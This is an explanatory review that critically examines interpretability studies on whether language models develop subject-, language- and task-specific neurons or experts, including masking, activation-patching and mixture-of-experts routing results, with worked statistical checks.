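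Zheng and colleagues report correlations between the average graphs of different subjects, but not between two averages from the same subject, which would not match perfectly either. One could measure this baseline by splitting the law questions at random into two halves, averaging the graphs in each half and correlating the two averages. If that correlation were only 0.95, the reported difference between law and mathematics could be due to the choice of questions, but if it were 0.99, the difference would need another explanation.

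The reported correlation between the average mathematics and physics graphs could hardly reach 0.98 if either average were very noisy, because random variation between questions tends to lower the correlation between averages. For law, the number of questions gives a rough idea of the noise. Suppose the edge weights in the average law graph have a standard deviation of 0.1, and each edge's weight also varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.1. With about 550 questions in each half, the split-half correlation would be 0.998. If the standard deviation between questions were 0.3, it would be 0.98.

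Law would be far from mathematics in either case, so that distance is probably real, but the finer differences among mathematics, physics and engineering might disappear. Even a real difference can come from vocabulary, since mathematics, physics and engineering questions are full of numerals, units and equations, and law questions have few of these. The clusters match common sense about which fields are related, as Zheng and colleagues point out, but comparing only how often each token occurs in each subject would probably produce the same clusters. Their result therefore fits equally well whether the model processes related subjects in related ways or processes every subject in the same way.

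### The comparison with the brain

Zheng and colleagues present the subject test as a search for an equivalent of the task networks that neuroscientists have observed in people. Brain scans show much the same pattern of correlations between regions during dozens of tasks as at rest. Tasks change this pattern slightly, with some changes common to many tasks and others specific to one. The default network would correspond to the pattern at rest, and the subject-specific deviations would correspond to the changes during a task.

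*Reconfigurable task-dependent functional coupling modes cluster around a core functional architecture* (2014) compared brain scans of people in 14 task states, from passively looking at a fixed point to demanding classification tasks. The correlations between the patterns in different states ranged from 0.69 to 0.82, lower than those between question subjects in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which were all above 0.9.

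This comparison doesn't show that the model is less specialised than the brain. Brain scans contain noise from many sources that a model's activations don't have, and noise lowers correlations. The tasks also differed more in the brain scans, where people stared at a point or sorted items into categories, whereas Qwen2.5-0.5B processed exam questions in every case. A closer comparison would be with people reading physics questions and law questions in the scanner. Rest has no obvious equivalent in a language model, which has no activity until it receives tokens.

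The comparison suggests a reason why the graphs are so stable. In the brain, the stability may arise because physical wiring favours a limited number of activity patterns. In a language model, the fixed outgoing weights of the MLP neurons could have a similar effect. If a neuron's weights are 0.5 for one coordinate and 0.4 for another, a positive activation raises both coordinates, whatever the text is about. Fixed weights would therefore produce a stable set of edges, and a change of subject would alter the edges by changing how often each MLP neuron is active. Under this explanation, the subject-specific part of the graph would indirectly indicate which MLP neurons a subject activates, but not whether the model depends on them.

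Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty. They can reliably detect the small changes in connectivity between rest and task, but have found it much harder to establish what those changes contribute to performing the task.

### Neuron 894

To look for causal evidence, Zheng and colleagues fixed one neuron's activation at a time, at −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and counted how many questions in each subject the model then answered differently. Intervening on neuron 894 in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, halfway through the network, caused 3.57 times as much change on questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) as on questions in the social sciences. They call it a "STEM neuron". They describe the findings as preliminary, but also as strong evidence that functional specialisation emerges in language models.

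In ablation terms, this is a claim about selectivity, and it goes beyond decodability because it involves changing the network. However, Zheng and colleagues found the neuron by trying interventions, not by examining the graphs, so the experiment doesn't test the conjecture that graph probing might identify specialised neurons. Showing that neuron 894 has unusual edges in STEM questions, or that its edges receive large weights in the subject probe, would have connected the intervention result to graph probing.

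Testing so many interventions also makes an extreme ratio likely to appear somewhere. Trying five values on each of the 896 coordinates in one layer takes 4,480 interventions, and covering all 24 layers would take 107,520. Suppose no neuron is specialised and every intervention changes 2% of answers in both groups. With 200 questions per group, that is about four changed answers in each on average, but the actual counts vary by chance. Around 5% of interventions, or about 45 neurons per layer for a single value, would still change at least 3.57 times as many STEM answers as social science answers, even excluding those that change no social science answers.

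With 2,000 questions in each group and the same rate of change, a ratio this large would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance, even among 100,000 interventions. The number of questions and the share of answers that changed therefore matter as much as the ratio. In either case, the usual remedy is to choose the neuron with one set of questions and measure its effect with another. The ratio would probably be smaller on the new questions, because chance tends to inflate the largest of many results. No independent group appears to have published a replication by October 2026. He and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, applied graph probing to vision–language models instead.

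Answers in some subjects may also be easier to change than in others. An intervention changes an answer when it makes another option the most probable. If the model's top two options have probabilities of 0.21 and 0.20, a small shift is enough, but at 0.60 and 0.15 the shift must be large. A model with half a billion parameters may well be closer to guessing on difficult physics problems than on psychology questions. In that case, interventions on most neurons would change more STEM answers than social science answers, and neuron 894 would be unusual only if its ratio were well above theirs. Interpreting its ratio of 3.57 therefore requires knowing the typical ratio for other neurons.

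Fixing neuron 894 at the same value for every subject also makes its effects hard to compare. If the neuron is usually around 1 in STEM questions and around −1 in social science questions, fixing it at −2 changes it by 3 for STEM but only 1 for social science. The larger effect on STEM could then come from the larger change in the neuron's value. Fixing the neuron at its average for each subject would reduce this problem, but the intervention would still be imprecise because neuron 894 is a hidden-state coordinate, not a single MLP neuron.

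Even a reliable and unusual ratio would measure how many answers changed, not how much ability the model lost. Suppose a model answers 20% of ten-option STEM questions correctly, and an intervention changes 100 of its answers regardless of whether they were right. About 20 answers would go from right to wrong. If the model now picks at random from the nine remaining options, about 9 of the other 80 would go from wrong to right. The 100 changes would therefore reduce the number of correct answers by only about 11. If the original answers were no better than guesses, the same intervention would change just as many answers without lowering the score on average.

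## Neurons selective for code, languages and academic subjects

The search that led to neuron 894 tested coordinates one at a time, so it couldn't detect neurons that matter only as a group. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) scored every MLP neuron in three models and switched off thousands at once. They also included code, which was missing from the test on exam subjects. The paper is an August 2026 preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

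Armstrong and colleagues studied the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which together have 939,008 MLP neurons. They ran the same analysis on two sets of domains. The first set was four groups of academic subjects: quantitative subjects (including mathematics, physics and formal logic), biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The second set was English encyclopedia text, short Python problems, Spanish and Chinese.

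### Domain share

For each neuron, Armstrong and colleagues averaged the absolute value of its activation over the tokens of each domain. Writing M_d for this average on domain d, the neuron's domain share is

σ_d = M_d / (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_K),

where K is the number of domains. Suppose a neuron averages 0.9 on code, 0.2 on English, 0.1 on Spanish and 0.1 on Chinese. The total is 1.3, so its share for code is 0.9/1.3 = 0.69. A neuron with no preference among four domains would have a share of 0.25 for each. Armstrong and colleagues treat a share above 0.60 as a strong preference, which requires a neuron to be more than 4.5 times as active on one domain as on the average of the other three.

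The share measures how selective a neuron's activity is and does not depend on how active the neuron is overall. A neuron with averages a hundred times smaller than those in the example would also have a share of 0.69 for code, though removing it would probably change very little. Masking neurons, which here means setting their activations to zero at every token, tests whether the model depends on them.

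Before choosing neurons to mask, Armstrong and colleagues set aside the 0.1% with the highest average activation over all domains, about 250 neurons in the Qwen model. Removing these neurons would impair performance in every domain and hide any difference between domains. They then ranked the rest by their share for a domain and masked the top 2%, which is 5,017 neurons in Qwen, 4,587 in Llama and 9,175 in Mistral.

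### Damage net of a random mask

Armstrong and colleagues measured the harm from a mask as the average negative log-probability per token with the mask in place, minus the same quantity with an equally large random set of neurons masked. Doing this for every mask and every domain gives a four-by-four damage matrix. The diagonal entries show the harm each mask does to its own domain, and the other 12 show the harm to the other domains.

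The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. Each nat of damage multiplies perplexity by e, or about 2.72. Two nats multiply it by 7.4, and 0.01 nats raise it by 1%.

### Academic subjects

No neuron in any of the three models had a share above 0.60 for a subject group, and 99% of neurons had no share above 0.388. A linear probe on the activations identified the subject group with over 85% accuracy. Subject is therefore easy to decode from the activations, as it was from the graphs of Qwen2.5-0.5B, even though no neuron is active mainly for one subject.

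Averaging can hide a neuron that responds to only one subject if it responds rarely. Suppose a neuron's absolute activation is around 0.1 on all tokens except one in a hundred in quantitative questions, where it is 10. Its average is 0.2 in quantitative questions and 0.1 in the other three groups, so its share is only 0.40. This neuron would fall below the 0.60 threshold, but it would still rank in the top 1% and could be masked.

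The masking results for subjects are less clear than the shares. Armstrong and colleagues measured damage as lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Depending on the model, the average loss was 0.121 to 0.181 on the matching subject and 0.031 to 0.076 on other subjects. They describe these matrices as flat and report a ratio between the two losses of 2.4 or less in every model. But the model that lost 0.031 on other subjects must have lost at least 0.121 on matching subjects, which is a ratio of at least 3.9.

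If the losses are fractions of all questions, as seems likely, masking a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 percentage points on that subject and 3 to 8 on the others, beyond the drop from the random mask. This would be moderate selectivity. The averages are harder to interpret because the elementary science mask lowered accuracy on all four groups. The other three groups had only about 200 questions each, so each of their accuracies has a standard error of up to 3.5 points. The result is good evidence against neurons that are active for only one subject, but weaker evidence against sets of neurons that matter somewhat more to one subject than to others.

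### English, code, Spanish and Chinese

The second set of domains gave a very different picture:

| Model | Neurons with a share above 0.60 | Mean damage to the matching domain (nats) | Perplexity multiplied by | Mean damage to other domains (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.14% | 1.82 | 6.2 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65% | 2.19 | 8.9 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84% | 3.37 | 29 | +0.006 |

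A loss increase of 1.82 nats would raise a perplexity of 4 to about 25. The four masks together cover nearly 8% of each model, so most of the masked neurons fell short of the 0.60 threshold. Large effects therefore don't require neurons that are almost exclusive to a domain.

Chinese accounts for much of the Mistral average. The Chinese mask raised loss on Chinese text by 8.58 nats, multiplying perplexity by more than 5,000, but raised loss on English text by only 0.013 nats. The other three domains in Mistral average 1.63 nats, or about a fivefold increase in perplexity. Armstrong and colleagues interpret the rise in the average from 1.82 to 3.37 nats as an effect of scale. However, the three models come from different developers and differ in training data as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate scale. All three are also small by 2026 standards.

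Armstrong and colleagues summarise each matrix by dividing the average damage on the diagonal by the average off it, which gives ratios from 37:1 to 595:1. The largest ratio is 3.37 divided by slightly less than 0.006. With a denominator of 0.001 it would have been 3,370:1, and with 0.02 about 170:1. A different random mask could easily shift the entries by a few hundredths of a nat, since that changes perplexity by only a few percent. In Qwen and Llama the denominator is negative, so the ratio is meaningful only if one ignores the sign. The difference between the two averages is much more stable, at 1.83, 2.25 and 3.36 nats.

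The near-zero damage to other domains follows partly from how Armstrong and colleagues chose the neurons. Zeroing the example neuron changes its activation by 0.9 on a typical code token but by only 0.1 or 0.2 on other text. A random neuron is more likely to be active everywhere. A mask on code neurons can therefore harm Spanish less than a random mask does, which would explain the negative averages. Choosing neurons this way doesn't guarantee damage to the target domain, because neurons can be active without being needed, but the code mask does remove more activity on code than the random mask does. A stricter control would use random neurons with the same total activity on code.

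The low overlap between the masked sets is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Jaccard overlap between any two of the four sets was at most 0.0029, while two random sets of 2% of neurons would have about 0.010. But most pairs of subject sets overlapped just as little, and masking them did not produce a comparable separation. Ranking neurons by share favours separate sets, because a high share for one domain leaves less for the others.

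These results support domain subnetworks for Chinese, Spanish and code when each is compared only with the other three corpora. The conclusion for code changes when mathematics is added to the comparison.

### Code neurons and school mathematics

Armstrong and colleagues tested each mask on 150 questions from GSM8K, the set of school word problems. They report these accuracies, in percent:

| Mask | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
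|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Compared with the random mask, masking the code neurons reduced GSM8K accuracy by 17.3 points in Qwen, 24.0 in Llama and 16.0 in Mistral. Masking the English neurons reduced accuracy less in all three models, even though GSM8K questions are in English.

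An accuracy p measured on 150 questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/150). For Qwen this is 3.9 points at 36.0% and 3.2 points at 18.7%, so the standard error of the difference is about √(3.9² + 3.2²) = 5.0 points. The 95% interval for the drop is roughly 7 to 27 points in Qwen, 16 to 32 in Llama and 6 to 26 in Mistral. Chance in the choice of questions is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in any of the models, although the size of the drop is uncertain. If every mask was tested on the same 150 questions, the true intervals are probably somewhat narrower.

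These intervals don't include the uncertainty from using a single random mask. In Qwen, that mask happened to raise accuracy by 5.3 points, or eight questions. Compared with the unmasked model, the code mask lowered accuracy by 12.0 points in Qwen, 32.0 in Llama and 22.7 in Mistral. Code does worst in either comparison, but the range of 16 to 24 points depends on which random neurons were masked. Repeating the test with 20 random masks would show how much the random baseline varies.

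Armstrong and colleagues conclude that code-selective neurons carry mathematical reasoning, but their results may also be explained by neurons that process formal notation in general. Mathematics was not among the four domains used to compute the shares, and encyclopedia text and translated sentences contain few operators or equations. If the neuron in the earlier example also averaged 0.9 on mathematics, adding mathematics as a fifth domain would reduce its share for code from 0.69 to 0.41 and give mathematics the same share. The neuron would have seemed selective for code only because the comparison left out mathematics.

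The masks might also have made the models worse at writing out a calculation or giving the answer in the expected form, without affecting how they reason. A general breakdown is less likely, because the masks did little damage to prediction outside their own domain. Measuring perplexity on the worked solutions, separately for numerals, operators and ordinary words, would help locate the damage.

In Llama, scores were also 13.3 points lower with the English mask and 10.0 points lower with the Chinese mask than with the random one. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the differences between models in the Chinese mask's effect to how much Chinese mathematics each model presumably saw in training. But the effects in Qwen and Mistral, −1.3 and +0.7 points, are too small to distinguish from zero or from each other. Alibaba's Qwen also probably saw more Chinese mathematics than Llama, yet the effect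 was larger in Llama.

### When active neurons are not necessary

Other work on languages gives a reason for caution about choosing neurons by activity. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). It measures how often a neuron is active in each language, rescales these frequencies to add up to 1, and computes their entropy, −Σ p log p. A low score marks the neuron as language-specific. With four languages, a neuron that is equally active in all of them scores 1.39, while a neuron with rescaled frequencies of 0.85 for one language and 0.05 for each of the others scores 0.59.

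In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) masked neurons chosen this way in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested the model on multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Masking the English neurons reduced the English score by 0.03 percentage points. Masking the Chinese neurons reduced the Chinese score by 0.6 points, and masking the Vietnamese neurons raised the Vietnamese score by 1.1 points. Each set of neurons was clearly more active for its own language, but the model hardly relied on them for these tests.

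Le and Li's own method works backward through the layers from the model's output, dividing the output's score among the neurons that contributed to it. This gives each neuron a relevance value for each text. The method selects neurons whose relevance for a language is unusually concentrated in a few texts, compared with other languages. Masking the Vietnamese neurons found this way reduced the Vietnamese score from 37.2% to 22.3%, about what random guessing among four options would give.

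The same mask reduced the English score from 45.8% to 35.2% and the Chinese score from 34.7% to 28.2%. Relative to the 25% expected from guessing, English lost half of its margin and Chinese lost two-thirds. These neurons matter to all three languages, though most to Vietnamese. For Chinese, the method did worse than random selection. Its mask reduced the Chinese score by 1.6 points, compared with 3.1 for a random mask, and reduced the Vietnamese score by more than the Chinese score. CRANE shows that a neuron's activity can fail to indicate whether the neuron is necessary, but it does not show that relevance is a reliable replacement.

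Armstrong and colleagues also selected neurons by activity, yet their masks had very large effects. This may be because they ranked neurons by the size of their activations rather than by how often they were active, or because they measured how well the model predicted running text. A model can become much worse at producing Chinese sentences and still pick the right letter on a Chinese exam. They tested their sets by masking, so their positive result for languages doesn't depend on activity alone. Le and Li's objection applies more strongly to the negative result for subjects, because a search by activity would miss a neuron that is equally active in physics and biology but matters in only one of them.

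Gurgurov and colleagues used LAPE to choose which neurons to train. They continued training three models on 12 less common languages, changing only the weights attached to each language's selected neurons, which made up between 0.2% and 1% of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, this improved performance in those languages more than training an equally large random set of neurons did, and left the MMLU score almost unchanged. Neurons selected by activity can therefore be good ones to train to improve a model's ability in a language, even where removing them does little harm.

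### Does the difference come from tokens?

Armstrong and colleagues propose that selective neurons form if, and only if, the training text is already separated by its tokens. Chinese and English share few tokens, so training on Chinese mostly adjusts weights that English doesn't use. Questions about biology and physics share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so training on either adjusts mostly the same weights. This account fits the moderate overlap that Gurgurov and colleagues found between the neurons for Slovak and Slovenian, and between those for Latvian and Lithuanian.

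The explanation is plausible, but Armstrong and colleagues didn't vary the training data, and languages differ in more than their tokens. Code is also harder to explain this way, because many Python keywords and variable names are English words.

Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to test the idea. In these models, each feed-forward block consists of many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If separate tokens were enough to produce separate machinery, the router should send tokens from different domains to different experts. Early analyses gave mixed results. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) lists the 2024 analysis of Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer, among those that struggled to find clear specialisation. The developers of OLMoE, a later open model with 64 experts per layer, did report experts that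 were chosen more often for particular domains.

More recent work suggests that a text's domain can be decoded from the routing without experts being reserved for particular domains. *GigaChat Family* (2025) reports that texts about sports, cooking, biology and programming formed separate clusters when each text was represented by how often it activated each expert in a Russian mixture-of-experts model.

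For each expert, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then grouped all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single domain would have all its features in one cluster, and random assignment would spread them over about 16.6 clusters. The averages were 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Each expert thus handles many unrelated kinds of text, though its features are slightly more related than chance would produce. The method allowed each feature to belong to only one expert, which may have made the experts look more varied than they are.

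One reason for the mixture is superposition, which favours combining distant topics in one expert. Another is that developers usually train the router to spread tokens evenly, which pushes code tokens toward many experts when a training batch contains mostly code. Lasy and colleagues limit this second argument to small batches, and OLMoE's 4-million-token batches probably contained many domains. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) similarly concludes that routing need not follow human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for it.

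Some analyses do find experts for code and mathematics, but their roles are narrower than either domain. In one layer with 128 experts, *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) lists separate experts for Python indentation, database-backed web applications and competitive programming. Another is labeled "integer arithmetic and algorithmic code notation", which spans both domains. A language model generated these labels from word clouds alone, so they describe only the experts' activity. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that an expert active on dense mathematical notation has a mainly syntactic role. It helps continue and close nested expressions, which code also requires.

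Hebrew and English use different scripts, so comparing them tests whether separate tokens are enough to make a model process two languages separately. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) classifies 73.4% of the experts in a Nemotron model as shared between the two languages. In a Qwen model, 56.2% of experts showed a preference for one language. The calculation may hide some specialisation because it averages experts with the same index over all layers, and expert 5 in one layer has no special connection to expert 5 in the next. The difference between the two models still suggests that tokens alone don't determine how separately a model processes two languages. A shared expert could also contain separate neurons for each language.

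Lasy and colleagues predicted routing from the current token alone and from autoencoder features, then compared the predictions by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. In OLMoE, the token alone scored 0.56 and the features 0.74. In gpt-oss-20b, the scores were 0.30 and 0.73. Routing depends on both the token and its context, and context apparently matters much more in gpt-oss-20b.

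Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined individual neurons inside the experts of six models. For chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, they ranked each neuron by the product of its activation, the router's weight for its expert and the size of its outgoing vector. The top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58% to 74% between two samples of the same domain, but by 15% to 24% between different domains.

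To separate the effect of domain from that of vocabulary, Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tokens that appeared in every sample. Just 6 to 11 distinct tokens qualified, though they made up 9% to 16% of the text. Between 74% and 91% of the difference between domains remained, whereas most of it should have disappeared if neurons responded only to the current token. Vocabulary could still contribute, because attention lets the surrounding words affect how the model processes a shared token, such as a comma in a Python program or a medical text.

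The differences extend to subjects within English. For multiple-choice questions, Zhou and colleagues compared everyday reasoning, mathematics, medicine and Chinese. The average overlap among the three English groups was at most 51%, a limit that assumes the Chinese neurons had nothing in common with the rest. Samples of the same group overlapped by at least 59%. Armstrong and colleagues found no subject neurons in their models, but the results are compatible because the highest-ranked neurons can differ between subjects without any neuron having a 60% share. Some of the difference may come from the style of particular datasets, because both samples of a domain drew on the same sources.

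Zhou and colleagues then removed the top 10% of neurons for each domain. Removing the code neurons reduced scores on two Python benchmarks to at most 0.4% in all six models, and removing the mathematics neurons reduced GSM8K scores to at most 1.1%. Removing a random 10% lowered scores by no more than 16 points on any task. However, they tested each set only on its own domain and did not exclude neurons it shared with other sets. When they selected only 6.25% of neurons, those exclusive to one of the nine groups of text made up only 28% to 40% of a set on average. The drop in code scores could therefore come from removing neurons that are also needed for mathematics. Testing the code set on GSM8K and the mathematics set on the Python benchmarks would show whether the two domains depend on different neurons.

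## Shared and separate neurons across 46 reasoning and language tasks

Sorting text by subject or corpus doesn't separate it by the kind of reasoning it requires. A history question and a biology question may both require recalling a fact, while one physics question asks for a definition and another for a long calculation. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and de Varda grouped 46 small tasks by the kind of reasoning they require. They searched six models for the MLP neurons behind each task, and found that the neurons for tasks of the same kind overlapped several times as much as those for tasks of different kinds.

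### Tasks and minimal pairs

The tasks belong to four domains, each modelled on a network that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain. Eight are language tasks, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether a rubber duck floats or sinks, nine test social reasoning, such as how somebody feels after losing a competition, and 20 test formal reasoning. Many of the tasks have never been given to people in a brain scanner, so the grouping is partly a hypothesis about which brain network each task would engage.

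The formal domain has three types of task:

- Nine arithmetic tasks cover addition and subtraction or multiplication and division, with two or three numbers, in symbols or in words, plus simple equations.
- Four logic tasks cover syllogisms and propositional logic, again in words or in symbols.
- Seven code and algorithm tasks include five that ask for the output of a short Python function. The other two ask the model to sort numbers or complete a sequence.

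None of these tasks involves writing a program or a proof, so they test small steps that mathematics and code require, not the two domains as a whole.

Each task consists of minimal pairs, usually about a thousand. A minimal pair is two prompts that differ in one detail and have different correct answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". In one code task, a function returns either item 4 or item 1 of a list of fruits, which changes the answer from "apple" to "banana". Both prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens.

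The six models are instruction-tuned and have between 24 and 123 billion parameters: Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5-32B, OLMo-2-32B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral-Large. Han and colleagues included a task for a model only if the model got both prompts right in at least 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Qwen2.5-72B met this threshold on all 46 tasks and OLMo-2-32B on 35.

### Attribution patching

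Activation patching can test whether a neuron matters for 86 + 15 by replacing its activation with the one from a run on 86 + 16. If this makes 101 less likely relative to 102, the neuron helped produce the right answer. Testing all 2.5 million neurons of Mistral-Large separately would take 2.5 million runs for a single pair of sums.

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once, from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find out how to adjust the weights. The score of a neuron is

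attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient.

The gradient measures how quickly the model's preference changes as the neuron's activation rises. The preference here is the logit of 101 minus the logit of 102, where a logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Three invented neurons show how the formula works:

| Neuron | Activation on 86 + 15 | Activation on 86 + 16 | Difference | Gradient | Attribution |
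|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| B | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Neuron A has the highest score because it both responds to the changed digit and influences the answer. Neuron B responds much more strongly, so a search by activation would rank it first, but the later layers hardly use it.

Suppose neuron C responds to the plus sign. The model might be unable to add without this neuron, yet the neuron's score is zero because both prompts contain a plus sign. Minimal pairs cancel out whatever the two prompts have in common, including much of the processing a model needs to read any text. Low overlap between two domains therefore shows only that the model uses mostly different neurons to choose between answers in each. The domains could share all the remaining processing, and this method would not detect it.

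The formula is also an approximation because it assumes that the preference changes at a constant rate between the two activations. Han and colleagues later checked the selected neurons by replacing their activations, but this check excluded any neurons that the approximation had missed.

### How much the tasks overlap

For each task, Han and colleagues took the neurons with the highest positive scores, up to 0.1% of the model's neurons (1,311 in Mistral-Small and 2,523 in Mistral-Large). The average Jaccard overlap was 12.9% between two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% between tasks from different domains. In every model, overlap was at least 3.5 times as high within domains as across them.

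They also grouped the tasks by overlap alone and compared the groups with the four domains. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and around 0 for chance agreement, was 0.78. The procedure always produced four groups, so it couldn't have revealed that formal reasoning splits naturally into two or three.

These figures all use the raw overlap. A diagram of the connections between tasks instead shows overlaps rescaled so that each task's values add up to 1, and it omits values below 5%. With 46 tasks, the average value is only about 2%, so domains that look unconnected in the diagram may still share neurons.

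Chance would produce far less overlap than 3.0%. If two tasks each pick a share p of all neurons at random, the share they have in common is p², and the expected Jaccard overlap is

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

For p = 0.001, the expected overlap between random picks is 0.05%. It would be higher if both tasks drew from the same limited pool. If only half of the neurons had positive scores, and these were the same neurons for both tasks, it would be 0.1%. The selected neurons also lie mostly in the middle and late layers, and limiting the random picks to the same quarter of the layers would give 0.2%, which is still a fifteenth of the overlap across domains.

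In Mistral-Small, two random sets of 1,311 neurons would share one or two neurons. The average overlap between tasks is 3.2% across domains, or about 80 shared neurons, and 11.1% within domains, or about 260. So a typical pair of tasks from different domains shares roughly 60 times as many neurons as expected by chance. The shared neurons could be ones that prepare any kind of answer or ones that compare two options, but we can't tell which from the overlap alone.

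The 260 neurons are only a fifth of each task's set, so two tasks from the same domain mostly rely on different top neurons. A domain's "module" is therefore a collection of partly overlapping sets rather than one fixed group of neurons.

The boundaries blur further when the sets are larger. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with four thresholds, shown here with the overlap expected of random sets:

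| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

The difference remained statistically significant at every threshold tested, so it does not depend on a single favorable threshold. But the ratio fell from 5.4 to 1.4. Han and colleagues point out that large sets overlap more by chance, but this explains only a little of the fall. Subtracting 2.6 points from both figures in the last row to correct for it raises the ratio only to about 1.5. Most of the change must come from neurons with moderate scores that serve several domains.

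### Replacing one task's neurons during another

To test whether the selected neurons matter, Han and colleagues replaced the activations of neurons chosen for one task while the model did another. For example, they could run the fruit-list function for item 4, but give the neurons chosen for addition the activations they would have had for item 1. If the answer changes from "apple" to "banana", some of those neurons also help determine which item the function returns.

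Over all 2,070 combinations, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The domains differed considerably:

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on the domain's other tasks (points) | Accuracy lost on other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
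| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal tasks weigh most heavily in the overall averages because they make up 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs. If each domain had the same weight, the average loss would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9. The result for social tasks is the weakest, and its difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

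The size of these losses depends heavily on the replacement values. An activation from the alternative prompt doesn't just remove information but also pushes the model toward the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this kind of replacement lowered accuracy on formal tasks by 32.9 points. Replacing the same neurons' activations with their averages lowered it by 8.0 points, and setting them to zero lowered it by 6.2. Other domains lost 0.6 and 0.7 points, respectively, in those two tests. The formal neurons are therefore clearly selective under any of these methods, but the model retained most of its accuracy on formal tasks without them.

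The comparison is between neurons chosen for different domains, with no random sets as a control. This matters less than usual here because replacing the same number of neurons chosen for other domains, which are known to be influential, lowered scores on formal tasks by only 1.9 points. Replacing a random 0.1% of neurons would be unlikely to lower them more than that, let alone by 32 points.

### Arithmetic, logic and code within formal reasoning

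Han and colleagues write that mathematics and code tasks share substantially more neurons than, say, mathematics and physical reasoning tasks. However, they average the 20 formal tasks as one group. Only 63 of the 190 pairs of formal tasks are of the same type, such as two arithmetic tasks, and the other 127 combine different types.

The average overlap of 14.2% could arise in different ways. If arithmetic, logic and code overlapped with one another by only 3.1%, as formal tasks do with other domains, pairs of tasks of the same type would need to overlap by about 37% on average. That is high but possible, because some of the tasks are nearly the same. For example, adding two numbers and adding three numbers count as separate tasks, and so do the versions of them written in words.

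The accuracy losses are harder to explain this way. If replacing neurons across types lowered accuracy by only 3.0 points, replacements within a type would have to lower it by about 90 points on average to produce the overall 32.0, which is nearly all the accuracy a model could lose. If replacements within a type lowered it by 60 points instead, replacements across types would lower it by about 18, six times the loss in other domains. At least some of arithmetic, logic and code must therefore depend on the same neurons.

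This doesn't show that arithmetic and code share neurons. The harm could be mainly between logic and code, and some of the code tasks contain arithmetic. One asks for the result of multiplying a variable by 4 and adding 3, and another multiplies numbers in a loop. Neurons used for multiplication should matter to these tasks whether or not a model has a separate subnetwork for reading Python. Comparing multiplication with the fruit-list task, which needs no calculation, would be more informative about mathematics and code as domains. A first step would be to report separate averages for the 63 pairs that combine an arithmetic task with a code task.

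### Whether the prompts alone could produce the pattern

Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings, so any model that represents word meanings might seem to have these modules. Han and colleagues tested this by running the same analysis on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. It got both prompts right in 77% of language pairs but only 3% of formal pairs, 5% of physical pairs and 9% of social pairs. The last three scores are well below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 tends to give the same answer to both prompts.

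In GPT-2, overlap was still 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, but most of this difference came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio was 1.6 and only borderline significant. So the prompts don't produce the finer division between formal, physical and social reasoning in every model.

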